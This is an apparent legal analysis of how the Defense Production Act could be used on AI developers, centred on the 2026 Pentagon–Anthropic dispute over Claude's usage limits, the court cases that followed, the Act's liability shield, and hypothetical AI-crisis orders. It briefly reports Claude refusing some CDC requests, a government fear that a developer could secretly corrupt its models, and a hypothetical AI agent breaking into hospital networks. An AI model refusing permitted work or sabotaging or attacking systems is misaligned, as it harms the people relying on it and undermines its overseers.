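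Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official said before the meeting, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

Amodei refused on February 26 and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

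The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Hegseth does not appear to have explained why he chose the designation over the Act. One likely reason is that he could soon replace Claude. Elon Musk's company xAI had just agreed to supply its model for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Using the Act would also have tied the military to a supplier that Hegseth had accused of "arrogance and betrayal". A compelled sale would still have brought Anthropic revenue, whereas the company estimated that the designation could cost it billions of dollars.

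### Supplying Claude first

It was never entirely clear what Hegseth would have ordered under the Act. The court record's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute, refers to supplying Claude without the usage restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) similarly describes a threat to use the software "anyway". But a senior official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself. The difference matters because the law is much more favorable to some demands than to others.

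The Pentagon could most easily have defended a demand for priority. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, a rated order could put the military's requests to Claude ahead of everyone else's. Rozenshtein considers this power well established and notes that agencies already use it for software and computing services. The order would have reached Anthropic even when the Pentagon got Claude through a contractor, as it often did, because a rating applies all the way down the supply chain.

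But the Pentagon already had Claude, so the two sides were not arguing about priority. Under an ordinary rated order, the Pentagon would have received the same product with the same two limits.

A rated order could have been useful to the government after the break. Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, but he cited no law that required this. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. If Anthropic had tried to withdraw Claude at once, Title I would have been the obvious way to stop it. The question did not come up because Amodei had already promised to keep Claude available for as long as the military needed it, on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

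### Supplying Claude without the contract limits

The second possible demand, probably the one Hegseth had in mind, was for the same model without the contract's two restrictions. The legal question is whether this is an existing product on new terms or a different product.

The government could argue that removing the limits would change the contract but not the product, since the model would keep the same weights and abilities. The district court's findings support this argument. The court described the usage policy as purely contractual and found that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used Claude. An order removing the limits would therefore have taken away Anthropic's right to object that the military had broken the contract, without giving the military any new technical ability.

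Anthropic could argue that its limits are part of the service it sells, and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. The grounds for refusing a rated order support this argument, since a supplier may refuse if it does not sell the product or if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale. The two limits had also been in the Pentagon's terms from the beginning. However, Anthropic had already loosened other terms for the department, which makes its usage policy look more like a set of negotiable terms than a fixed feature of the product.

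The Commerce Department can override both grounds, but Hegseth would have needed either that department's help or a direct order from Trump.

The allocation power was probably the government's better option. Section 101(a) lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense, and a ban on usage limits could be one of those conditions. Bullock thinks neither side's argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

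This reading seems to fit the Act's text, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Congress wrote that power to divide up scarce goods. A court might ask what the government was allocating if Claude was not scarce and the military already had as much as it wanted. An order whose only purpose was to rewrite a contract would look more like regulating the seller than distributing a service.

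Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is more confident that the government would lose. He told Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, that the Act had never been used to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The closest earlier case may be the California gas orders of 2001, which made suppliers sell to a utility they had a normal commercial reason to refuse. But the suppliers did not have to change their product, and they did not object to how the utility would use it.

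### Retraining Claude

Even without the contract limits, Claude might have refused some surveillance tasks, because Anthropic trains it to follow general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. A commercial version had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon might have needed Anthropic to retrain Claude to be sure it would perform any lawful task.

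A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal emergency officials have taken the view that the Act can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, the former military judge, disagrees. Rozenshtein quotes his argument that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it intended one.

The government does have one textual argument, because the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item and officials could describe retraining as development. But a court that applied the major questions doctrine would want clearer authorization than a phrase in a definition.

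Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that helps courts carry out their existing authority. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request because the government was asking for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the Pentagon's legal position would have been stronger than the FBI's. Judges might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its own product.

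Enforcement would also have been hard. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so an order could bind Anthropic but could not stop its researchers from quitting. A court can easily tell whether a factory has delivered a radar set, but it would have had much more trouble deciding whether an unwilling developer had done its best to retrain a model. The Pentagon would then have had to rely on the retrained model in combat.

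The government also could not have taken the model's weights under the Act and retrained them itself, because the Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953. The Selective Service Act would not have helped either, since it covers only goods.

### Constitutional defenses

Anthropic would have had little constitutional protection against a demand to put government contracts first, since courts have long accepted that the government can regulate the order in which companies fill contracts. A claim that the government had taken Anthropic's property without compensation would probably have failed too, because the government pays for what it orders.

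Forcing a developer to retrain a model raises a more serious First Amendment question than forcing it to drop contract limits. If a developer's choices about how a model should behave are editorial judgment, forcing the developer to remove them would make it express values it rejects. *Moody v. NetChoice* did not settle whether the First Amendment protects such choices. A contract clause that forbids a use is mainly a condition of sale, and an order to drop it would not make Claude express anything new.

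Anthropic could also have argued that an order was retaliation for its public criticism of the Pentagon. This defense depends on the government's motive and could have been raised against any of the three demands. Retaliation would have been harder to prove for an order under the Act than for the designation, because a government that compels a sale at least appears to want the product.

A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because willful refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court to block the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days.

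### Can a company be both essential and a risk?

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Rozenshtein made the same point. In August 2026 the district court used the contradiction against the government, citing Hegseth's threat to invoke the Act as evidence that he did not really see the company as a saboteur.

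The threats can reasonably be seen as consistent, since Hegseth presented them as alternatives and a supplier can be both essential and risky. The more a military depends on one factory for its shells, the more reason it has to worry about the owner. It might sensibly force him to keep producing while it looked for another supplier, then stop buying from him. The six-month phase-out fits this pattern fairly well.

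However, the reply works only for some risks, such as a supplier refusing or delaying. The designation rested partly on a fear that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its models. If Hegseth believed that, he could still have ordered the company to keep supplying a version the military had already tested, but ordering it to build a new version against its will would have been reckless.

Other government conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

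### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon used two procurement laws to exclude Anthropic, and challenges under each law go to a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. The California court blocked the government's actions later that month and ruled against the government in August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the exclusion in April, during the war with Iran. It upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

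| | District court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The difference in wording may explain part of the disagreement, since it is easier to show that a domestic supplier is "any person" than that it is an adversary. But the courts also read the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the limits Anthropic builds into Claude, which had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an operation abroad. The district court thought that bargaining stubbornly and in public does not make a company a potential saboteur.

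Neither court decided what the Defense Production Act allows, but each court's reasoning gives some support to the side it ruled against. The district court found that the usage policy was purely contractual, which supports the government's argument that Claude without the policy is the same product. The D.C. Circuit emphasized restrictions built into the model, which supports Anthropic's argument that Claude without limits would be a different product.

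On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

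If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have less need to threaten companies with the Act. It can instead exclude a supplier that refuses its terms, which may be a stronger threat than a compelled sale to a company with many defense customers. But exclusion does not help if the military has no substitute for the product.

### What a threat can achieve

The Act's conditions apply to orders, not threats, so an official who only threatens to use it does not have to make a written determination, get Commerce's cooperation or choose among the three demands. The company usually has no order to challenge in court, and it has to prepare for the worst of the three. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win a lawsuit as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and that the legal uncertainty may therefore have helped him.

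Anthropic refused within two days, and neither the threat to use the Act nor the threat of a designation changed its mind. The Act was probably the less frightening of the two. The worst likely outcome was a lawsuit that Anthropic had a good chance of winning, and the military would still have been paying for Claude during the case. The designation put Anthropic's business with other companies at risk, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns.

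The threats may have influenced other companies more, but this is hard to measure. Several of Anthropic's competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before February 24, so the ultimatum can't have caused those agreements. OpenAI made its deal right after the break, but it had already been negotiating. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared similar treatment. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies how far the government was willing to go.

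Threats also create legal risks for the government. Hegseth's threat became evidence against him in the California case. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that a threat can itself be unlawful if its purpose is to suppress speech. In that case, a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the gun group.

Using the Act this way also carried a political risk. Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, Democrats on the Senate committee responsible for the Act, accused the administration of trying to "extort American companies" and predicted, in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, that this use would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the law. After the designation, Warren called on Congress to restrict such uses of national security powers in *Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Labeling American Company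 a Supply Chain Risk*. Congress extended the Act in September without limiting Title I, so the consensus has survived so far. But Hegseth never issued the order the senators warned about, so their prediction is untested.

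## Can the Act suspend safety rules or liability?

An order under the Defense Production Act can have an effect similar to waiving safety laws, although the Act does not give the president a general power to waive them. Section 707, the liability shield, protects companies from some of the legal consequences of obeying an order, and a valid federal order overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The limits of both are unclear because courts have seldom ruled on them. In 2020, meatpacking companies used the Act to resist health officials and lawsuits without receiving an order.

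### What the shield covers

Section 707, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, protects everyone from "damages or penalties" for anything they do or fail to do "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the Act. A Commerce Department regulation, *15 CFR 700.90*, repeats this protection for companies that follow the department's rules on rated orders. The Energy Department's priority rules, in the eCFR's *Miscellaneous Provisions*, contain the same wording.

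Much depends on what counts as "compliance". Suppose the Navy places a rated order for ship paint, and the paint maker delays a hardware chain's order to fill it. That delay results from compliance. If the factory dumps solvent into a river while making the paint, the pollution doesn't result from compliance, because the order didn't require the dumping.

The outcome is less clear if the Navy's deadline is so tight that the factory can meet it only by skipping a safety inspection. The company could argue that the order indirectly caused it to skip the inspection. But the company could have rejected the deadline and offered a later date, so a court might decide that it had a lawful alternative.

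The shield also covers only damages and penalties, so its wording does not seem to stop a court from ordering the factory to shut down a dangerous machine.

In 1950 the section protected a person only for acts resulting from "his compliance". Congress deleted "his" in 1952 to protect a company that breaks a contract because its supplier had to obey an order. The protection can therefore apply all the way down a supply chain, as a priority rating does.

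### Late airliners and informal orders

The main case on what counts as an "order" arose from the Vietnam War. Between 1965 and 1968, Eastern Air Lines signed contracts for nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which became part of McDonnell Douglas in 1967. Ninety arrived an average of about 80 days late. McDonnell Douglas blamed the delays on the war, because its engine and landing gear suppliers had put military work first.

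In many cases the government had never formally ordered companies to give military orders preference. Airliners and most military aircraft then had the same DO priority rating. The Defense Department had asked to remove the airliners' rating, but it withdrew the request when the industry agreed to informally give particular military orders preference. Officials told companies that if they resisted, a formal directive would follow.

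The trial judge instructed the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay, and Eastern won about $24.5 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the judgment and ordered a new trial. In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, Judge Ainsworth (1976) held that the government's informal but concerted pressure counted as an order under section 707. He reasoned that otherwise companies would insist on formal paperwork before helping in a war, and the law would treat reluctant suppliers better than willing ones.

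The protection still covered only the delays that this pressure had caused, and Eastern argued that the real cause was bad management. Ainsworth also repeated an earlier ruling that section 707 mostly restates an old rule of contract law, which excuses a company from a promise it has become impossible to keep. The exception is its protection for companies that obey an invalid order. The decision therefore offers little help to a company that has injured someone, even though it takes a broad view of what counts as an order.

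### Agent Orange and injury claims

From 1964 to 1968 the government used the Act to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam to destroy forest cover and crops. The military dictated the formula and allowed no label on the drums except an orange band. Veterans later sued nine manufacturers, claiming that a toxic byproduct called dioxin had made them ill.

The manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, then asked the government to repay their shares of the settlement, about $21.9 million in total, and more than $9 million in legal costs. Thompson argued that the government had forced it to make the product and that section 707 implied a promise to cover its losses.

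In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), six of the eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part rejected this argument. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity". A company can use the section as a defense in court, but the government does not have to reimburse a company that loses or settles.

The Court did not decide which claims the immunity covers. In its 1995 brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the immunity protects a company only from claims by customers whose orders the government's work has delayed or displaced. The appeals court had taken the same view. On this reading, section 707 covers the risk that a priority order will force a company to break other contracts. It does not cover the risk that a product will hurt someone, because that risk exists under any government contract, whether or not the company was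 free to refuse it.

The brief also cited the section's history. The 1942 law that preceded it protected companies only from claims over "any default under any contract or order". Congress dropped those words in 1950 without explaining why in the committee reports. The Department of Justice thought it very unlikely that Congress would have changed injury law so much without discussing it.

But the deletion can support the opposite conclusion, since the remaining words are not limited to contracts. A 1952 Senate report described the section as protecting people from liability "under contract or otherwise". A company in Thompson's position also has a better claim to protection than an ordinary contractor, which can refuse to make a product it thinks is dangerous.

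The narrow reading is still more likely to prevail, because courts have repeatedly refused to extend the shield this far. In 1995, for example, another appeals court held in *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp.* that section 707 did not protect Hercules from liability under federal environmental law. However, the government may not always argue for the narrow reading, because an administration that badly needed a company's help could favor a broad shield.

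A separate rule, the government contractor defense, matters more in injury cases. It protects a company that built a product to the government's specifications if it warned the government about any dangers that only the company knew of. Nearly 300 plaintiffs who had refused to join the Agent Orange settlement lost on appeal because of this defense.

### The meatpacking order

By mid-April 2020, COVID-19 was spreading through American slaughterhouses, and state and local officials had closed some of them. On April 28, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (2020). He found that meat and poultry met the conditions in section 101(b) for controlling a civilian market and gave the Title I powers over them to Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue.

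The order told Perdue to "take all appropriate action" to keep processors running in line with federal safety guidance. It warned that state closures might conflict with that guidance. But it did not itself order any plant to open, and it did not suspend any safety rule or mention lawsuits. It also could not make anyone go to work, because Title I excludes employment contracts.

Tyson's lawyers drafted a proposed order, according to *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), a staff report from the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Tyson and another large meatpacker, Smithfield, wanted the order to protect them from local health departments and from lawsuits over sick workers. Trump's order adopted the draft's themes and its use of the Act. Earlier that month, an industry representative had complained that health departments were "showing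 up unannounced at plants".

The staff also found reason to doubt the shortage used to justify the order. Smithfield's chief executive had publicly warned that a plant closure was pushing the country "perilously close to the edge" of running out of meat. Three days later he asked industry representatives to announce that there was plenty of meat, with enough to export. The Act does not require anyone to check a president's finding that a material is scarce.

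After the order, the Department of Agriculture wrote to states and companies. It told companies that closed plants "should" reopen once they had followed the safety guidance, and that it would take action under the Act "if necessary", which it never did. But department officials tried to use Trump's order on the companies' behalf, according to Fortune's *Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19* (2022). In August 2020, the poultry company Foster Farms asked a department official to help block a local health department's response to an outbreak.

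Perdue said at the time that workers' health and safety was "paramount", according to Food Safety News' *Updated executive order to meat industry no more closures* (2020). Smithfield told Fortune that it had spent more than $900 million to protect workers and was right to share its concerns with the government.

The Select Subcommittee found that in the first year of the pandemic, more than 59,000 workers at five of the largest meatpacking companies caught COVID-19 and at least 269 died. It also cited a study that linked meatpacking plants to between 236,000 and 310,000 cases and between 4,300 and 5,200 deaths by late July 2020, including cases in nearby communities. These figures don't measure the effect of Trump's order, because some of the infections came before it and many plants would have stayed open without it.

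### What the courts decided

When workers and their families sued Tyson Foods in state courts, the company relied on the order to try to move the cases to federal court, under a law for people "acting under" a federal officer. It also argued that the order and the Act overrode state injury law. In its *Petition for rehearing en banc* (2022), Tyson wrote that protecting the food supply had depended on "the displacement of state and local regulators with conflicting priorities".

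A few trial judges accepted at least part of this. In *Johnson v. Tyson Foods, Inc.*, a federal judge in the Western District of Tennessee refused to send a worker's case back to state court. In *Wazelle v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (2021), a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas did the same. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tyson Workers Get Covid Safety Case Revived by Fifth Circuit* (2022), the Texas judge accepted the argument that Trump's order overrode the workers' claims. But the Fifth Circuit (2022), which reversed him, said the defense he found plausible came from the federal meat inspection law.

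The appeals courts rejected Tyson's attempts to stay in federal court. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods, Incorporated*, Judge Willett (2022) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that Trump's order had "no immediate legal effect", since it only gave Perdue a power he never used. "Tyson was exhorted, but it was not directed," he wrote. The Eighth Circuit had ruled against the company in a similar case from Iowa in 2021.

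These rulings settled which court would hear the cases, but not what section 707 covers. The advocacy group Public Citizen filed a brief arguing that the shield did not apply to Tyson and later reported that the Fifth Circuit agreed, but Willett's opinion does not discuss the shield.

*Glenn* is also hard to reconcile with the airliner case, which the same appeals court decided in 1976. Aircraft suppliers had followed informal requests because they expected a formal order if they refused, and the department's letter to meat companies contained a similar warning. However, the military had asked suppliers to put particular work first, while the letter only encouraged plants in general to reopen. The legal tests also differ. "Acting under" a federal officer means helping to carry out the government's own work, and a company can comply with an order without doing that. So a meatpacker could still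 have argued that the letter was an order under section 707.

Tyson would probably have lost anyway. Both the letter and Trump's order told plants to follow federal safety guidance, and the workers in *Glenn* claimed that Tyson had ignored it. If they were right, their injuries resulted from the company's failure to comply.

State law did more to protect Tyson. On May 23, 2025, the Iowa Supreme Court let the families of four dead Tyson workers sue the company's executives and supervisors, but not the company, The Gazette (2025) reported. A lower court had dismissed the whole case because it considered workers' compensation the only remedy, according to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. Iowa law also bars most COVID-19 claims, but Legal Newsline reported that it has an exception for recklessness. The families needed five years to establish whom they could sue, partly because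 Tyson had taken the case to federal court.

Trump's February 2026 order on phosphorus and the weedkiller glyphosate, like the meatpacking order, gave the Secretary of Agriculture power to act under Title I. That alone does not make a company's ordinary sales "compliance" with an order. If the Secretary ordered a company to make more glyphosate and users sued over harm to their health, a court would face the question that *Hercules* left open.

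### If an AI system under a rated order causes harm

Suppose hackers attack the power grid, and the Energy Department places a rated order with a frontier AI developer for a model that can find and disconnect infected equipment. The developer delivers the model, which disconnects a healthy substation by mistake. A hospital loses power and a patient dies.

The shield would most clearly apply to claims by the developer's other customers. If the order used up so much computing capacity that a bank's access to the model slowed down, the bank probably could not collect damages. The 1952 amendment would probably also protect a software company that missed its own deadlines because it relied on the same model. Under *Eastern Air Lines*, an urgent phone call from an official might be enough to trigger the protection if a formal order would have followed a refusal. But the developer would not be protected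 if its own poor planning caused the slowdown.

The patient's family would have a much better chance of winning a lawsuit. On the narrow reading, section 707 does not cover their claim. On the broad reading, the result would depend on what caused the mistake. If the government had bought an existing model, the flaw was probably there before the order. If the order had required the developer to remove a safeguard, such as a human check before each disconnection, the developer could argue that the death resulted from compliance.

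The government contractor defense might not help much either. The makers of Agent Orange followed a formula from the military, but a developer usually designs and trains its own model. The Energy Department might specify the task but not how the model should perform it. The defense would be stronger if the department had approved detailed requirements and the developer had disclosed its worst test results, because the defense does not protect a company that hides a known danger.

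If neither defense worked, the developer would have to pay. Some laws let the government promise to cover a defense contractor's losses, but after *Hercules* a developer could not count on such a promise unless it was in the contract.

The liability shield would not cover the developer's unrelated business. If the developer also chose to release the model to the public without adequate testing, the shield would not cover that release.

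### If the order conflicts with state AI rules

Suppose a state requires developers to test a new model for 30 days before anyone uses it and to report serious accidents, but the Energy Department wants the model in ten days.

The developer would have to report the hospital's power failure because it could do so and still obey the order. The testing rule is more difficult, but the developer could start by telling the department that it needs 30 days. If the department agreed, there would be no conflict.

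If the government insisted on ten days, the developer could not obey both the order and the state rule. If the order was valid, the state rule would probably not apply to that delivery, but it would probably still apply to the developer's other releases. The wording of section 707 also seems to protect the developer from a state fine for skipping the tests. On the narrow reading it would not, and the developer would have to rely on the conflict with federal law. The appeals courts in the meatpacking cases never reached that argument, so they offer little guidance.

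If the state sought a court order to stop the delivery, section 707 would probably not help the developer, because it covers only damages and penalties. The court would have to decide whether the federal order overrode the state rule. The Energy Department could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the order which state requirements the developer should still follow.

Federal safety duties would be harder to avoid. The rule that federal law overrides state law does not apply when both duties are federal, and *Vertac* suggests that section 707 does not excuse violations of other federal laws.

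If the developer doubted that the order was lawful, section 707 would give it another reason to obey first and sue later, even if it thought the order was unsafe. A developer that complied would keep its protection from liability if a court later struck the order down, but one that refused would have no such protection if the order turned out to be valid.

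## What could the Act do in a future AI crisis?

In an AI crisis, the government could use the Act to make developers answer questions, take computing capacity for its own projects, or get a new model before its developer has finished testing it. It could also protect developers that agreed to slow down together, although that would probably take much longer. With AI, officials have used the Act only to make developers answer questions, so this table's estimates of how fast each action could happen are inferred from the statute, the regulations and the Act's use in other industries.

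| Use | Main power | Likely speed | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Section 705 | Days to send, weeks to answer | Commerce |
| Chips and computing time | Title I | Days for one order, weeks for a whole market | The buying agency, plus the president for a civilian market |
| Early delivery of a model | Title I | Days to weeks | The buying agency |
| Coordinated slowdown | Section 708 | Probably months | The president, a sponsoring official, the Attorney General and the companies |

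The first three uses depend on Congress renewing the Act. Section 708 is permanent, but the definitions it relies on are not.

### Mandatory reports after an incident

Suppose an AI agent breaks into hospital networks, and officials want to know whether other developers' models could do the same. Commerce could send those developers a survey under section 705, as it did in January 2024. An official would have to define the survey's scope and purpose and confirm that no agency already had adequate data. Commerce has already written most of the questions, so this survey could go out much sooner after an order than the last one did.

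The government would need a new rule to require regular reports. Section 709 normally requires at least 30 days of public comment, but an official can issue a temporary rule immediately by finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the wait impracticable. The public then gets at least 30 days to comment before the rule becomes final.

The Trump administration's policy of voluntary cooperation would not prevent any of this. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. That provision does not rule out surveys, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

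The link to national defense would also be stronger than in 2023, since hospital networks are critical infrastructure and the attack would already have happened. But a company that had voluntarily shared its test results could argue that the government already had adequate data. That argument would probably fail if the survey covered the incident itself.

The main weakness is that the government would depend on what the companies knew and were willing to admit. A developer may not understand why its model misbehaved, and the fine for refusing to answer is trivial for a large company. Section 705 allows inspections and sworn testimony, which would help, but Commerce would need people who could understand what they found.

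Some members of Congress would prefer permanent requirements. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make reporting and monitoring mandatory and have the Energy Department run an evaluation program, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

### Chips, power and computing time in a war

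In a war, the military might suddenly need far more computing capacity than it had bought, for example to find flaws in its software before an enemy did. It could get that capacity most quickly by placing a rated order with a cloud provider. The provider would have to put the military's work ahead of its unrated customers, including any AI developer renting the same chips to train a model.

Such an order could greatly delay a commercial training run. If the military took half of the chips from a run that would otherwise last 29 days, the run would take about 58 days. If the model was too large for the remaining chips, the run would have to stop until the military finished using the others.

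The provider would have two or three weeks to accept the order, but could accept it the same day. Commerce could issue a directive to speed up the process. Taking chips from a warehouse or production line would work the same way, but taking electricity would be harder. A data center already has a power connection, so the military would usually do better to take over its computing time than to move the power elsewhere. A rated order can put a government project first in line for a new transformer, but the project would still have to wait for the transformer to be built.

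To divide up chips across the whole economy, the president would first have to make the two findings in section 101(b), on scarcity and on hardship for civilian buyers. Both would be easy to make in a war that cut off chips from Taiwan. He might not need them to divide up cloud computing, because section 101(b) mentions only materials and computing time is a service. A cloud provider could argue that the findings were still required because the government was really distributing its chips. No court has ruled on the question.

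The Act's greatest weakness in an AI crisis is that most of the leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, where an American rated order has no legal force. The government could redirect chips already in the United States but could not use Title I to make a foreign manufacturer produce more.

### Could an allocation halt a training run?

The 1950s provide some evidence that the government can use the allocation power to stop an activity. In October 1950 the National Production Authority, then part of the Commerce Department, banned new construction of racetracks, bowling alleys and other places of amusement. It soon limited how much aluminum and copper manufacturers could put in civilian goods. Under Commerce's current regulation, an allocation directive can still require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to stop using particular materials, services or facilities.

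A training run uses chips and a data center, so in principle a directive could forbid a company to use them for that purpose.

But the orders of the 1950s, including those that affected bowling, were meant to save steel and other scarce materials for defense. Commerce's regulation reflects this purpose. Its stated policy is to use allocations only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the economy.

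The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), a case about wartime fuel rationing. Officials had cut off a dealer's supply because the dealer had broken the rationing rules. They acted under a 1942 law whose wording Congress later reused in the Act. The Court allowed the cutoff because a dealer who wastes fuel makes a shortage worse, but indicated that it might have ruled differently if officials had acted for reasons unrelated to distributing fuel.

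The government could probably stop a training run to use the chips for something else, but probably not merely because the model might be dangerous. In that case, the chips would sit idle, which is hard to describe as allocating them. This is an inference from old cases about other goods. The government could respond that the Act lets the president allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. If officials had evidence that a model would attack the power grid, a judge might hesitate to rule that halting its training was unlawful. But a court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably want clearer authorization from Congress.

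Officials who wanted to stop a training run could also use military need as a pretext, ordering the whole cluster for a project that barely needed it. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the military about its needs.

### Delivery before testing is finished

Suppose an enemy is attacking the power grid, and a developer has a new model that seems unusually good at defending networks. The developer is two weeks into a planned six-week safety review. The Energy Department could place a rated order for the model, with delivery due in three days.

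The developer would have to offer the earliest date it could meet, so the dispute would be about whether it "could" deliver a model it had not finished testing. The rules do not mention safety tests. The developer could argue that testing is part of making the product, as it is for a jet engine. It could also argue that it does not yet sell the model to anyone, which is a ground for refusal unless Commerce directs otherwise. Both arguments seem reasonable, and both would be stronger if a law required the tests.

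For now, no federal law backs an AI company that delays a model over safety concerns. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by NPR, reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over such concerns on September 28, 2026. If an agency had ordered that model under Title I the next day, OpenAI would have had to justify the delay by its own judgment alone.

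During the pandemic, the government used rated orders and purchase commitments to speed up vaccine manufacturing, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to authorize each vaccine before anyone outside a trial could get it. The Act sped up production but did not establish whether the vaccines were safe. AI models have no such regulator. In the spring of 2026, some officials compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both the May draft and the final order disclaimed any authority to require approval.

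The checks on an order for early delivery of a model would be weak. The buying agency could test the model, and the developer could ask a court to block the order, but the Act does not require anyone to certify that the model is safe to use. The liability shield would also give the developer a reason to comply with the order before challenging it in court.

A rated order needs a buyer, so the government probably could not use one to force a model's release to the general public. It could order the model for its own use or have utilities and hospitals place rated orders for it. Limiting the release to these buyers would reduce the danger somewhat, although an undiscovered flaw in the model could do serious harm in a power grid.

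### Why a slowdown raises antitrust problems

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts might treat a coordinated pause this way. A company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damages.

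Safety might not excuse it either. In a 1978 case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Each developer can lawfully pause alone, but Anthropic has argued that this would mainly change which company is ahead. A useful pause would need a trigger, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help prove an illegal agreement.

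This problem has already arisen. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for an industrywide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

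*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements are now in the complaint. An article in the online journal Just Security notes that the ordinary ways to get reassurance from antitrust officials often take months.

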